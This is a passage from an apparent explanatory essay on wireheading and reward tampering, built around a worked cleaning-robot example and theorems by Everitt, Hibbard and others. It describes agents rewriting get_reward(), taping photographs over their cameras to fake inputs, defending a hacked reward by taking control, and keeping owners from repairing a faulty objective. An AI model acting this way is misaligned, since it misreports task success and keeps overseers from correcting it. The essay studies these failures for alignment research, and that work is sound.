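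Critics replied that a capable agent would defend its hacked reward, and that the surest defence would be to take over everything that might threaten it. If the agent didn't defend itself, its developers would probably switch it off and try another design, so the valve would delay the danger but not prevent it. Developers also want systems that do useful work, so they would block the easy hacks even without safety researchers' help.

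One participant suggested that, instead of making itself safe, the agent could edit its predictions so that they always gave a 100 per cent chance of survival. The reply was that the agent would have to evaluate this edit using its current predictions, and according to those, believing that it was safe would do nothing to keep the reward coming.

Part of the disagreement came from two meanings of "wireheading". A robot rewarded for the number of blue pixels its camera records could wirehead in either sense. It could seize the outside reward channel by holding a blue screen in front of the camera. Its planner would be unharmed, and it would then try to stop anyone taking the screen away. Or it could edit its pixel-counting routine to always return a large number. Some participants thought that a robot that did this would have no further reason to care about the world.

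The robot would not necessarily be harmless if its planner still added up future rewards, because it could still lose them. The cleaning robot's edit to get_reward() changes the number that the planner reads but leaves the planner working. To become inert, the robot would have to damage the planner too, for instance by giving every plan the same predicted value of 10, so that it had no basis for choosing between them. But a robot that could foresee this would expect to be unable to defend itself afterwards, and would prefer an edit that spared the planner. An agent could still disable itself by accident, before it understood that it was editing its own code. Even then, it might already have written a second program, on another machine, to protect its reward.

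Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* describes a recent idea similar to the safety valve. It tentatively proposes that if training leads a system to hack its rewards, developers should steer the resulting motivation towards a benign form of reward-seeking. They could then satisfy that motivation when the system is in use, so that it has less reason to cheat. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* argues similarly that refusing a system something easy to provide can needlessly turn a cooperative situation into an adversarial one. Both proposals rely on the system wanting something that developers can easily supply, rather than on it going inert. That is more plausible if the system wants a capped reward over a short horizon than if it wants to increase a number that grows with every chip it acquires.

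## When would an agent decline to rewrite its objective?

A hedonistic agent judges a change to its objective function by how the new function would score the resulting future. The main objection to the wireheading argument is that a sensibly designed agent would score every plan, including the edit, with its current function. The cleaning robot's current function counts clean floors, so it would give a low score to an edit that leads the robot to stop cleaning.

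Suppose the robot parks after the edit, and only 1 per cent of each later camera frame looks clean. With γ at 0.9, the two-step edit is worth about 0.08 under the current get_reward(), against 6 for actually cleaning. The robot can predict that the new routine will return 1 after the edit, but it doesn't use that number to choose.

A routine that returned a million would be no more attractive, because the million would never enter the score. Greater patience, which made a hedonistic robot more inclined to edit, makes this robot less inclined to do so. With γ at 0.99, cleaning is worth 60 and the edit is worth about 1.

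In their later paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues call this way of planning current-RF (reward function) optimisation. The idea predates the name, and its early versions differ in what they protect.

### Rewrites that need a proof

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a hypothetical program that can rewrite any part of itself, provided it first proves that the rewrite is useful. One part of the program deals with the outside world. Another part searches for a replacement program together with a proof that switching to it is better than carrying on. The proofs start from axioms about the hardware, the program's own code, the environment and the utility function u. The statement to prove has the form

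u(switch now) > u(keep searching)

Schmidhuber's machine uses its present utility function, u, to evaluate both making a change and not making it. He notes that the machine could even replace u, but only if the new function is provably better according to the old one. If u measured how clean the floor was, replacing it with "return 1" would fail this test, because the machine would stop cleaning.

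Schmidhuber says that a proof about a rewrite has to cover everything that follows from it, including any further rewrites the new program would make. This requirement is meant to keep a harmless first rewrite from leading to a harmful later one, but it also means the machine must pass up changes it can't prove are improvements. Unlimited computing power wouldn't remove this limit, because Gödel showed that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

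The proof requirement protects u but not what u counts. In Schmidhuber's typical example, u is the expected sum of the reward inputs over the machine's remaining life. Suppose get_reward() ran in a separate box and sent its results to the machine. Rewriting the box would increase the sum without changing u. The sum has no discount, so with T steps left, honest cleaning is worth 0.6T and the two-step edit is worth T − 2. The machine would edit the box if it had more than five steps left and could prove that the edit would work.

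Schmidhuber himself mentions a similar outcome. In some environments, which he calls uninteresting, the most rewarding policy is to repeat one pleasure-giving action forever, as fast as possible. The machine may then delete most of its software, including the part that searches for proofs.

### The chess robot and its register

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification, unless their designers explicitly counteracted the tendency. According to Self-Aware Systems' *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), an agent whose goal is to play good chess should resist changing that goal if it would then play good chess less often. In Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a chess robot resists even the addition of checkers to its utility function, because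 playing checkers would take time away from chess.

Omohundro discussed wireheading in a conference talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). He thought the danger depended on how the designers formulate the utility function. A chess robot will have a register that records how many games it has won. If its goal is to maximize the number in the register, it can increment the register without playing chess. Omohundro says designers avoid this problem if they formulate the goal in terms of what they want to happen in the world.

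Goal preservation prevents wireheading only if the agent's goal wasn't about the register to begin with. In the register example, the robot's goal was always a large number in the register, so it doesn't abandon its goal when it increments the register. It would even have a reason to resist a programmer who tried to make it care about chess.

### Using a function and mentioning it

In *Learning what to value*, Dewey offered a design to replace the reward maximiser, which he called an observation-utility maximiser. It has a utility function U that scores a whole history h of actions and observations. The two designs maximise different expectations:

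reward maximiser: E[ r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ ]

observation-utility maximiser: E[ U(h) ]

In the observation-utility maximiser, the box that sent rewards to Dewey's reward maximiser is instead part of the planner. The planner runs each predicted history through the box and takes the action whose predicted histories score highest on average. The unaltered box scores even the histories in which it is later altered, so the alteration itself doesn't raise their scores.

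Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, compares this to the philosophers' distinction between using a word and mentioning it. For example, the statement that "dirt" has four letters is about the word, not the substance. The reward maximiser tries to maximise whatever function is in the utility module at the time, while Dewey's agent tries to maximise the function that is there now. Similarly, an employee who wants to please whoever is manager could succeed by getting an easygoing friend appointed to the job. An employee who wants to please Anna, the current manager, gains nothing from having her replaced.

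Some critics thought that Dewey's distinction would not hold in a real machine. They argued that any such machine needs some hardware to calculate the utility and other hardware to pick actions that make the result large, so it is a reward maximiser in two parts. One of them described a reward maximiser whose rewards are all 0 except the last, which equals the utility of the whole history. This agent behaves exactly like an observation-utility maximiser.

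Dewey replied that in his framework the rewards arrive from the environment as part of what the agent observes, so nobody can simply define them to equal a formula. He also said that his agent uses its current calculator to choose between futures, and doesn't aim for futures in which the calculator will show a large number. The critics' construction is algebraically valid, but it doesn't bring back the incentive to tamper, because no action can change how a history scores if a formula fixes the reward for every history. The label "reward" matters less than whether the agent calculates the score now or some device will calculate it later.

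An agent uses its present utility function to decide whether to adopt a new one. This answers another objection, that an agent able to read its own code would compare the available utility functions and adopt the one that gave it the most utility. Suppose the present function is F₀ and the alternative, F₁, always returns the maximum. Switching to F₁ scores very high under F₁ but very low under F₀, and the agent chooses with F₀ until after the switch. To adopt F₁, it would have to want a high score regardless of which function produced it, which is the hedonistic goal again. A designer could build in that goal, but it doesn't follow from being able to read one's own code.

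Demski found a strange case in which the incentive returns even though the utility function never changes. Suppose the function is defined as whatever an ideal human society would decide is best after long deliberation. No machine can run that deliberation, so the agent has to estimate its result. Suppose it concludes that the ideal society would simulate the real world, including an exact copy of the agent, and that the copy could break out and control the society's decisions. Since the copy does whatever the agent does, the agent could in effect decide what its utility function values, and choose something easy to satisfy. Demski suggests having the agent ignore any influence its actions have on its estimate of the function. The case is far-fetched, but it shows that a fixed definition doesn't remove the incentive if the agent's choices help determine what the definition implies.

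### Whose utility and whose policy

To avoid harming itself, an agent has to score the future with its present utility function and correctly predict which policy will choose its actions in that future. Everitt and colleagues (2016) separate these two requirements by comparing hedonistic agents with ignorant and realistic ones. Ignorant and realistic agents both use their present utility function. An ignorant agent predicts the future as though its present policy will always choose its actions, while a realistic agent predicts that whatever policy it installs will choose its actions from then on.

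With h, h′ and E as before, π for the present policy and πₜ₊₁ for the policy that follows from the action, their measures are:

hedonistic: Q(h, aₜ) = E[ uₜ₊₁(h′) + γ V(h′, π) ]

ignorant: Q(h, aₜ) = E[ uₜ(h′) + γ V(h′, π) ]

realistic: Q(h, aₜ) = E[ uₜ(h′) + γ V(h′, πₜ₊₁) ]

In the ignorant and realistic measures, V also uses uₜ to score every later step. For these agents, installing a new utility function therefore matters only through its effect on later behaviour.

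The table shows the three measures applied to the robot, assuming, as before, that the edited robot parks and that 1 per cent of each later frame looks clean. If the edit takes no time, the robot also cleans normally during the step when it makes the edit.

| Robot | Function that scores the future | Policy it expects to act | Value of an instant edit | Value of a two-step edit | Value of cleaning |
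|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | new | either | 10 | 8.1 | 6 |
| Ignorant | present | present | 6 | 4.86 | 6 |
| Realistic | present | new | 0.69 | 0.08 | 6 |

The ignorant robot turns down the two-step edit only because it expects to lose two steps of work before going back to cleaning. It is indifferent to the instant edit, so a small side benefit would be enough to persuade it. For example, if overwriting get_reward() freed memory for a better map of the house, the robot would expect to clean more floor and would make the edit.

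Theorem 15 of the paper generalises this indifference. If two policies differ only in the changes they make to the agent's program after some history, they have the same value by the ignorant measure. Both policies take the same action in the world, so the agent expects the same observations, and its present function gives them the same score. From the next step on, the calculation assumes that the agent still follows the old policy, whatever it has installed, so the modification doesn't affect the value.

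An ignorant agent therefore has no reason to seek or avoid harmful changes to itself, and it may make one by accident. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its own computer. Agents designed to see themselves as separate from their environment, like Alexei at his video game, are usually ignorant in this sense. Even an agent that accurately models how edits would change its behaviour is ignorant if its measure of value leaves those changes out.

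Theorem 16 concerns a realistic agent whose initial policy is optimal by the realistic measure. The agent may modify itself many times, but at every step the action it takes is as good, by its original utility function, as the action its original policy would have taken. It might rewrite its code to run faster, but it won't make a change that leaves it worse off by that utility function.

The proof is by induction. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and is considering a new policy that would act badly after some possible observation. It could instead take the same action in the world and keep its original policy. Both options give the same score for the present step and lead to the same observations with the same probabilities. The new policy does no better than the original after any of those observations, and does worse after at least one. Because the model requires the agent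 to give every observation a nonzero probability, the new policy has a lower expected value, and the agent doesn't install it. Any policy it does install will therefore act optimally at the next step, and the same argument applies to each later step.

A realistic chess agent that found the setAgentUtility command would thus not use it, because doing so would make its later self worse at winning games. The guarantee covers only situations that the agent's own choices can lead to, so a later policy might contain terrible instructions for a position that the agent will never reach.

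Bill Hibbard proved a weaker result in 2012, that at least one optimal policy makes no modifications. This also holds for ignorant agents, even though some of their optimal policies are disastrous. Theorem 16 is more useful for safety because it covers every optimal policy, however the agent breaks ties. It doesn't show that the original function was good. Everitt and colleagues call it nearly tautological that realistic agents do well by their original function, since that is what these agents maximise.

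### Edits that a realistic agent would make

Both theorems rely on the 2016 model's assumption that the agent's beliefs and utility functions do not depend on its modifications. Omohundro's talk lists three kinds of agent that would want to change their utility functions, and none of them fits the model.

Omohundro's oddest example of an agent that would rewrite its objective is one whose utility is the total time for which its stored utility function has the value zero, so its best plan is to overwrite the function with zero. Everitt and colleagues' 2016 model rules this out by not letting utility depend on modifications. Omohundro also describes an agent whose utility function is so large that storing it takes a lot of resources. This agent might delete the parts it never expects to need. In the 2016 model, a utility function takes up no space, so an agent would gain nothing by trimming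 it. Omohundro considers both cases unlikely in practice.

His remaining case involves other agents. An agent might add a desire for revenge to its utility function, even though taking revenge would leave it worse off, and then show its code to a rival to give the rival a reason not to attack. This breaks the assumption about beliefs, because the rival's behavior depends on what it reads in the agent's code. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue more broadly in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* that an advanced AI might change its utility function in order to cooperate or bargain better. This exception deserves more weight than the other two, since an AI system might often deal with people or machines that can inspect it.

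An agent might also accept a new function to avoid something worse. Self-Aware Systems gives the example of a system that has become very poor and takes payment to promote a marketer's products. Suppose the robot's owner will scrap it unless it accepts a routine that also penalises noise. The robot predicts that with the new routine it would keep 40 per cent of the floor clean. Its current get_reward() assigns 4 to that future and 0 to being scrapped, so a realistic robot accepts. Without the threat, it would compare that 4 with the 6 it expects under its current routine and resist the change, which is a drawback if the owner had good reason to want the change.

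Theorem 16 also counts a change as harmless if it looks harmless given the agent's beliefs. Designers often make learning agents take occasional random actions so that they don't get stuck with false beliefs. This exploration usually lowers expected utility, and Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent might therefore edit itself to stop exploring, and could then keep a mistaken belief for good. They also want later work to relax the assumption that the agent knows what each modification will do, because a real agent would have to learn the effects of its edits and could get them wrong.

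### A goal that refers to nothing inside the computer

Contributors to the forum LessWrong debated whether any physical machine could have a goal it wouldn't cheat on. One side described a program that runs on a computer inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. The program contains a complete description of this world, including a copy of itself. It searches through possible outputs until it proves that one would lead to many paperclips, then writes that output to a register connected to machinery outside the computer and halts.

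A critic asked why the program wouldn't choose something easier. It could send a glider, a small pattern that travels across the grid, into its own computer to change the definition of the goal so that the goal counted as achieved. The critic considered this a perfectly valid solution to the problem the designers had set, whether they liked it or not.

The program's defender replied that its goal doesn't refer to any location inside the computer. The program is like a search for a whole number that solves an equation. Returning a certain number might launch a glider that rewrites the stored equation so that the number solves it, but the search moves on to the next number because this one doesn't solve the original equation. The critic answered that a physical agent could still dissolve the coating on a RAM chip and attach a wire, or feed fake input to its own senses.

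The defender is right about the RAM chip. A program that ranks outputs by how many paperclips they lead to will rank attaching a wire low, even if it could easily attach one. This example refutes the claim that every machine with a goal would wirehead if it could.

But the example leaves out much of what makes the problem hard. The program starts with a perfect description of its world, receives no input and acts only once. The defender suggested that it could build a second machine that does take input, but admitted that this was unsatisfying because it leaves the whole problem to the first machine without explaining how to solve it. A machine that learns through sensors has only an incomplete picture of the world. Another contributor pointed out that this picture can still represent paperclips separately from the machine's own record of them, so a goal can refer to the paperclips. The critic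 then asked whether the machine could distinguish two events that leave the same trace in its picture. If it can't, both events count the same toward any goal defined over that picture.

Fake input is the critic's strongest example, and Theorem 16 does not protect against it. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic chess agent won't change its utility function but might still make the chess program report false wins. Yampolskiy shared the critic's doubt that the problem was solved. He concluded in 2013 that wireheading remained unsolved for rational self-improving machines above a certain capacity, although many people thought that such machines would choose not to wirehead.

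The cleaning robot's current function scores camera frames, and a photograph of a clean floor scores 1. If the robot loses one step of reward while taping such a photograph over its lens, the plan is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 under its current function, compared with 6 for cleaning. A realistic robot would therefore tape up the photograph and leave get_reward() unchanged.

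## Why does this case stand for reward tampering in general?

Taping a photograph over the lens and rewriting get_reward() both raise the robot's score without making the floor any cleaner. The designers assumed that the robot could affect the score only through the floor: the robot vacuums, the camera captures a cleaner floor, and the routine returns a higher number. Each trick uses a causal path that bypasses the floor. Everitt and colleagues, who use causal diagrams in their 2021 paper on reward tampering, want the agent to influence the reward only through the state of the world and not through the reward function, because people rarely get any value from the function itself.

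Rewriting the function is the simplest bypass because the robot only has to write a few bytes to memory, without fooling a sensor or a person. This makes it a good example of why an agent would tamper, but a poor guide to preventing tampering, since closing one path can leave others open. For example, the realistic robot values the two-step edit at 0.08 but the photograph at 9.

### Six places to intervene

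Majha and colleagues extend their causal graphs from the reward signal and the reward function to four other parts of an agent that its own actions might change.

| What the agent changes | How the robot could do it | When it has an incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Reward signal | Overwrite the cell that holds 0.92 | When it maximises the number it receives |
| Reward function | Replace get_reward() with "return 1" | When the function installed later will score later steps |
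| Observation | Overwrite the pixel grid with a clean frame | When the reward depends on observations |
| Sensor mapping | Rewrite the camera driver so that every scene comes out clean | When the reward depends on observations |
| Stored belief | Write "clean" across its map of the house | When the reward depends on whatever belief is in memory |
| Belief-updating routine | Install one that treats every frame as proof of a clean house | When the reward depends on whatever belief is in memory |

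The list has three pairs, each with a value and the routine that produces it. In each pair, as with the memory cell and get_reward(), only a change to the routine lasts.

Majha and colleagues point out that a real reward function always uses some observation of the world's state, which the agent may be able to corrupt. The robot's routine uses pixels, so the robot can gain reward by changing them. If the reward depended directly on the true state of the world, a false observation would gain the agent nothing.

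### A blue tile in a small grid

Majha and colleagues tested four of the six interventions in AIXIjs, an open-source simulator for agents modelled on AIXI. The agent moves around a square grid, 7 to 20 cells on a side, that contains walls and a reward dispenser. Bumping into a wall gives a large penalty, an ordinary move gives a small one, and stepping onto the dispenser gives a high reward with a fixed probability. The agent starts with the layout of the grid, except for the dispenser's position. It plans with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible sequences of moves and explores the promising ones further.

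One blue tile in the grid tampers with the agent when the agent steps on it. In a version that already came with the simulator, the tile fixes the reward signal at the largest whole number that JavaScript handles safely, about nine quadrillion. Majha and colleagues added three versions:

- The tile replaces the reward function with one that gives every state the maximum reward.
- It replaces all future observations with observations of reward dispensers.
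- It replaces the sensor mapping, so that every location looks like a dispenser.

The agent went for the tile in all four versions, as the causal graphs had predicted. It sometimes missed the opportunity because its computing power was limited, but it wireheaded consistently once the experimenters let it plan far enough ahead. They describe the required depth only as "high enough". It must at least cover the distance to the tile, since a planner that simulates six moves will never simulate standing on a tile seven moves away.

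These tests confirm that a planner takes a bypass when its model contains one. They are weaker evidence about whether a real agent would find one, because the experimenters put the tile on the board and the agent knew the board. The reward of nine quadrillion also made even a very long detour worth taking, whereas a reward capped at 1 might not have. Majha and colleagues did not test the two interventions on beliefs.

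### The delusion box and its threshold

Ring and Orseau's delusion box represents every way of faking an input with a single device. At first, the box passes on every observation unchanged, so an agent that leaves it alone sees the world as it is.

An agent that is unsure whether it has such a box has to weigh the possible gain against the risk of wasting its time. Let p be the probability it gives to the box's existence, and r the average reward per step that it expects from honest work in a world with a box. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Ring and Orseau compare two bounds:

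using the box: at least p × 1

leaving it alone: at most p × r + (1 − p) × 1

If the box exists, using it brings a reward of 1 at every step. If it doesn't exist, the attempt might bring nothing, while an agent that never tried might earn as much as 1. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

p > p × r + 1 − p

Moving the terms in p to the left gives p(2 − r) > 1, or

p > 1 / (2 − r)

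For the robot that earns 0.6 a step by honest cleaning, the threshold is 1/1.4, or about 0.71. An agent that earns nothing honestly needs a probability above 0.5, and one that earns 0.92 a step needs about 0.93. As with rewriting the function, an agent that does its job well has less reason to tamper.

The formula gives an upper limit on the probability the robot needs before it would use the box, because it is based on the most pessimistic assumption about each option. If the robot would earn 0.6 by cleaning whether or not the box exists, and nothing from a failed attempt, it would use the box at any probability above 0.6. If it would still earn 0.6 after a failed attempt, any probability above zero would be enough. The argument also requires the agent to become confident that the box exists, and Ring and Orseau assume that it has already explored enough for that.

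### Which agents leave the box alone

Ring and Orseau give the box to four kinds of agent, and three of them use it. The reward maximiser needs to replace only the reward, so it can still see the world. Ring and Orseau suggest a comparison with human drug use, but note that this agent can still reason.

The goal-seeking agent matters more for this argument because its utility function is fixed. It gets a utility of 1 when its observations show that it has achieved its goal, and each step of delay halves the value of success. Suppose three observations in a row would satisfy the function, and producing them without the box would take ten steps. The agent will use the box once the box's probability exceeds 2³⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 128, if not before. It then gives its function false evidence of success without changing what counts as success. Ring and Orseau remark that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would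 not prevent this either.

The prediction-seeking agent uses the box because it can easily predict a sequence that it wrote itself. Only the knowledge-seeking agent abstains. Its utility increases as its observations rule out more candidate descriptions of the world. Observations that it programs itself contain no information about anything outside the box, so they can't rule out any world that contains such a box. To learn more, it must observe the real world. Ring and Orseau claim that this agent won't use the box consistently, so it may still experiment with it occasionally.

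They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. But most designers want a machine to do something other than learn. A knowledge-seeking robot, for example, might study the dirt in the kitchen instead of cleaning it up.

### Why a fixed function doesn't fix its inputs

Scoring the future with the present function removes the motive to rewrite that function, but not the motive to fake what it reads. As before, let Θₜ be the bytes of the reward function at step t. Let Oₜ be the observation at that step, and let k be the step at which the agent makes its plan. The two ways of scoring step t are:

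hedonistic: R(Oₜ; Θₜ)

current-RF: R(Oₜ; Θₖ)

No action the agent takes now can change Θₖ, the bytes in effect when it made its plan. Overwriting the memory cell doesn't help either, because the planner calculates its own scores and doesn't need the number in the cell.

Oₜ remains in both formulas. The robot has today's function but must predict next week's camera frame. That frame will depend on what is in front of the lens, and the robot can put a photograph there. If the robot predicts the frame accurately, placing the photograph will therefore look like a good plan to it.

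In 2021, Everitt and colleagues named this problem RF-input tampering. In one of their hypothetical examples, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that lets the car appear to be at its destination without going there, so the car stops driving. As a real example, they say that people build virtual-reality headsets partly to fool their own reward systems into registering more interesting surroundings.

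It is hard to say exactly what counts as tampering with an input. A robot changes what its camera sees whenever it turns its head, and this is acceptable. A photograph placed in front of the camera doesn't damage it, and the camera still records what is in front of it. Everitt and colleagues therefore look at the relationship between the input and the features of the world that matter for the task. The agent tampers if it pushes that relationship outside the range the designers intended. The cleaning robot's camera should show a cleaner floor as the floor gets cleaner, but it doesn't when a photograph blocks its view.

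One illustration of the problem is a grid in which an agent earns reward for the diamonds it sees in a goal area. The agent can see only four squares at a time. Whenever it visits a certain tile, it adds a fake diamond to its view of one of those squares, as though it had taped a small picture to its camera lens. The agent gets the most reward by visiting the tile until all four squares show diamonds and then walking to the goal area, without having to push a real diamond.

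Sharing one camera between the agent and its reward function gives some protection against tampering, because an agent that blocks the camera also loses its own view. If get_reward() had a separate camera on the ceiling, the robot could cover that one and still see where it was going. Everitt and colleagues therefore expect a stronger incentive to tamper when the agent and the function use different observations.

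The reward function could also take as input the whole history of the agent's actions and frames, including the arm movement that put the photograph over the lens. It could then give 0 to every later frame. Everitt and colleagues show that if some fixed set of instructions reliably does the task, a history-based function exists that rewards only an agent that follows those instructions. In practice, a designer who could write that function could more easily program the instructions directly. A useful function would have to distinguish honest work from fakery in cases that nobody had listed.

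### Scoring the floor instead of the picture

In response to the delusion box, Bill Hibbard (2011) proposed in *Model-based Utility Functions* that the agent first learn a model of the world from its actions and observations, and then calculate utility from that model. He gives the example of his dogs, which are out of his sight but which he believes are resting in the kitchen. He cares about how they are, not what he can see of them. He can watch a film without losing track of them because he knows the film is make-believe.

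Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, write the difference as two formulas for a single action a:

reward maximiser: V(a) = Σ P(s | a) P(r | s) r

utility agent: V(a) = Σ P(s | a) u(s)

Here s is a possible state of the world after the action, including the state of the sensors, and r is a reward the agent might receive in that state. The sums run over all the possibilities. If the robot covers its lens while only 1 per cent of the floor is clean, it can be certain of a reward of 1, so the reward maximiser values the act at 1. A utility agent whose u measures the clean share of the floor values it at 0.01, because the second formula doesn't include the reward. Everitt and Hutter compare the two agents to people offered the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives its users pleasant delusions but makes them useless to the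 real world. The reward maximiser would enter the machine and the utility agent would refuse.

The agent can't see s directly, so Hibbard has it average over what its model considers possible. If h is the history of actions and observations, q the model it has learned and z a possible history of the model's hidden states, the utility is

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) u_q(h, z)

The history h has to include actions because the agent needs them to interpret what it sees. A camera frame showing a clean floor is good evidence that the floor is clean only if the agent hasn't just taped up a photograph in front of the camera. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) makes the related point that the utility must depend on the entire history because the model does.

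Hibbard supports the proposal with two small worked examples. In one, a switch keeps its position for four steps and then takes a random one. At each step, the agent guesses the switch's next position and gets a utility of 1 if it is right. It can watch the switch or use a delusion box to choose what it sees. If it keeps watching, it guesses correctly on three steps out of four and half the time on the other, for an average utility of (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it keeps the box on, it loses track of the switch and averages 0.5. It therefore leaves the box off. An agent that got utility for matching its guess to its observation could use the box to score 1 every time.

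For this to work, the agent must learn that the switch is different from its view of the switch. It can learn this by briefly turning the box on just after the switch has changed, then turning it off. The agent then sees the earlier position again, so something other than the observation must have stored it.

The cleaning robot would reason in a similar way. Suppose that with the photograph over its lens it could still vacuum from memory and keep 40 per cent of the floor clean. Allowing for the lost step, covering the lens is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, compared with 6 for cleaning with the lens uncovered. The next table compares all three ways of scoring the future, under the same assumptions as before about the two-step edit.

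| What the robot scores at each future step | Rewriting get_reward() | Taping up the photograph | Honest cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number get_reward() will return then | 8.1 | 9 | 6 |
| The predicted frame, by today's function | 0.08 | 9 | 6 |
| The predicted floor, by today's function | 0.08 | 3.6 | 6 |

### What the model has to get right

Hibbard acknowledges that he has two examples and no general proof that agents of this kind won't delude themselves. In both examples, the agent earns its utility by guessing something correctly, so it benefits from good information. In other tasks, information is valuable only if it leads to better actions. Hibbard notes that in a fully predictable world, an agent that has learned an accurate model no longer needs to observe. Using a delusion box would neither help nor harm such an agent.

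Designers also need a way to refer to something in a model that the agent hasn't learned yet. Hibbard suggests giving the agent specifications, such as descriptions or images, to match against the model once it exists. A specification may match nothing, in which case the agent fails or keeps looking, or it may match more than the designers intended. The robot's model would probably contain one variable for the floor and another for the picture of the floor. If the two had always agreed during training, "the clean area" could describe either, and if the robot settled on the picture, the photograph would again satisfy its objective.

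Everitt and Hutter add that a designer may be unable to understand the agent's model. The utility function has to take the agent's internal description of the world as input, and in a neural network that description may be unintelligible to humans.

In a short later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), Hibbard responds to the worry that an agent's model might be inaccurate. He argues that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems than wireheading. If he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, for example, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. Bad models can cause such errors, but those errors tend to show up quickly, whereas a robot that has confused the floor with a picture of the floor can clean properly for years before it discovers that a photograph of a clean floor would also satisfy its objective.

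Many systems learn their models by predicting future observations, and Everitt and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that such a model needs to keep track of something only if it could affect a later observation. In their diamond grid, the agent can clear the fake pictures from its view by trying to add a fifth, so the real diamonds may become visible again and the model needs to track where they are. If the robot glued its photograph on permanently, no later frame would depend on the floor. A model trained only to predict frames could then stop representing the floor, which would leave the utility function with nothing to score.

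### Beliefs are in memory too

Majha and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that gets more reward the more order it believes there is. The robot has to store its beliefs about the floor somewhere, so it might find them in memory and overwrite them with the most rewarding belief. It might also replace the routine that updates its beliefs, so that every observation supports that belief. They wonder whether an agent that updated its beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence, would have any room or incentive to do this, but they leave the question open.

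Whether an agent has a reason to tamper with its beliefs depends on which beliefs it scores. Suppose the robot is considering a plan to write "clean" across its stored map and then park. If it scores whatever the map will contain, the plan gets a high score. If it instead uses its present model to predict what would happen to the floor, the plan gets a low score, because the model doesn't predict that writing to memory removes dirt. The robot faced the same choice with get_reward(), and the remedy is the same.

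Everitt and colleagues build this remedy into their belief-based agents, which score future states of the world with the model they have at the time of planning. A realistic agent of this type may want to protect its model from change, partly because two models can encode the same belief differently. Suppose the robot's current model represents 90 per cent confidence that the floor is clean as (0.9, 0.1), and a replacement represents it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the old encoding would treat the new model's belief as 90 per cent confidence that the floor is dirty, and would reward the opposite behaviour. The robot might therefore resist an update that would improve its model. An agent that plans as though its present model will always choose its actions does not have the goal of protecting that model, provided that the reward function stays fixed and the model affects the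 world only through the agent's actions.

Everitt and colleagues say that belief-based rewards solve input tampering only if the reward function interprets the beliefs correctly. Otherwise, the agent could look for real situations that produce beliefs the function misinterprets. In that case, no one has edited the beliefs, and they may be true.

The six interventions are only partly alike. An agent can evaluate the future with its present objective function and model, which removes the motive to change either. It can't do the same with observations, because future observations come from the future world. To remove the motive to fake them, designers have to specify something the observations are evidence of and give the agent a goal that refers to it.

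### One word for different acts

Writers have used "wireheading" for different parts of this list. In their 2016 paper on self-modification, Everitt and colleagues use it only for subverting evidence or reward from outside the agent, as do Everitt and Hutter in a companion paper. By 2021, Everitt and colleagues were saying that tampering with the reward program or its output is sometimes called wireheading, and they had a separate name for tampering with the inputs.

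| Work | Is rewriting the objective function wireheading? | Is faking its inputs wireheading? |
|---|---|---|
| Everitt and colleagues, 2016 | No | Yes |
| Everitt and Hutter, 2016 | No | Yes |
| Majha and colleagues, 2019 | Yes | Yes |
| Everitt and colleagues, 2021 | Yes | Called RF-input tampering |
| Africa and Ting, 2025 | Yes | Yes |

Hibbard considers the delusion box an exact analogue of Olds's rats when the agent is a reward maximiser, because in both cases an action raises the reward received. Agents without a reward signal have no exact counterpart to the rat's electrode, but he thinks the box is the natural way to extend the term "wireheading" to them.

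Majha and colleagues define wireheading by behaviour. They compare an agent that can act on its own parts with one that can affect only the outside world, and they count any action on those parts as wireheading. This definition covers all six interventions, but they concede that it might also cover some desirable ones. An agent that repaired a mistake in its own reward function would be wireheading by this definition.

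The boundary between wireheading and reward hacking is also unclear. Africa and Ting treat wireheading as the part of reward hacking in which an agent interferes with how its reward is computed or observed. They separate it from the rest because a badly chosen reward function needs a better specification, while wireheading calls for a design in which the agent can't control its reward signal. Their examples of reward hacking include a robotic gripper that learned to place itself between a camera and an object so that it seemed to be holding the object. But the gripper made the camera image misleading about whether it held the object, which is close to what Everitt and colleagues call input tampering.

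The common claim that an agent with a stable goal won't wirehead is correct, under the assumptions of Theorem 16, if wireheading means rewriting the objective function. But in the 2016 sense of the word, the realistic chess agent is a counterexample, because it might still fake its wins.

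## Can an objective be corrected or learned without inviting tampering?

An agent that protects its objective will protect a wrong one just as firmly. Suppose a programmer made a sign error, so get_reward() returns the dirty share of each frame instead of the clean share. A realistic robot uses this faulty routine to score every plan, including the plan of letting its owner repair the code. After the repair the robot would clean, and the faulty routine scores clean floors close to 0, so the robot scores higher by keeping its owner away from the code. Under Theorem 16, a realistic agent keeps optimizing for its original function, even if that function contains mistakes.

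*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) lists three reasons designers might want to change an agent's objective later: they may have specified it wrongly, the agent may have learned it wrongly, or people may change their minds. An agent is corrigible if it doesn't resist changes made through the proper channel. It is difficult to build an agent that accepts such changes but has no incentive to make its own.

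### Rocks, diamonds and a user

In their 2021 paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues study this difficulty in a small grid. The agent starts in the top row, with a wall immediately to its right and a user on the tile below. Beyond the wall, in the top right corner, is a goal area. The grid also contains one diamond and two rocks, which the agent can push by walking into them. Two tiles at the lower left hold the parameters of the reward function:

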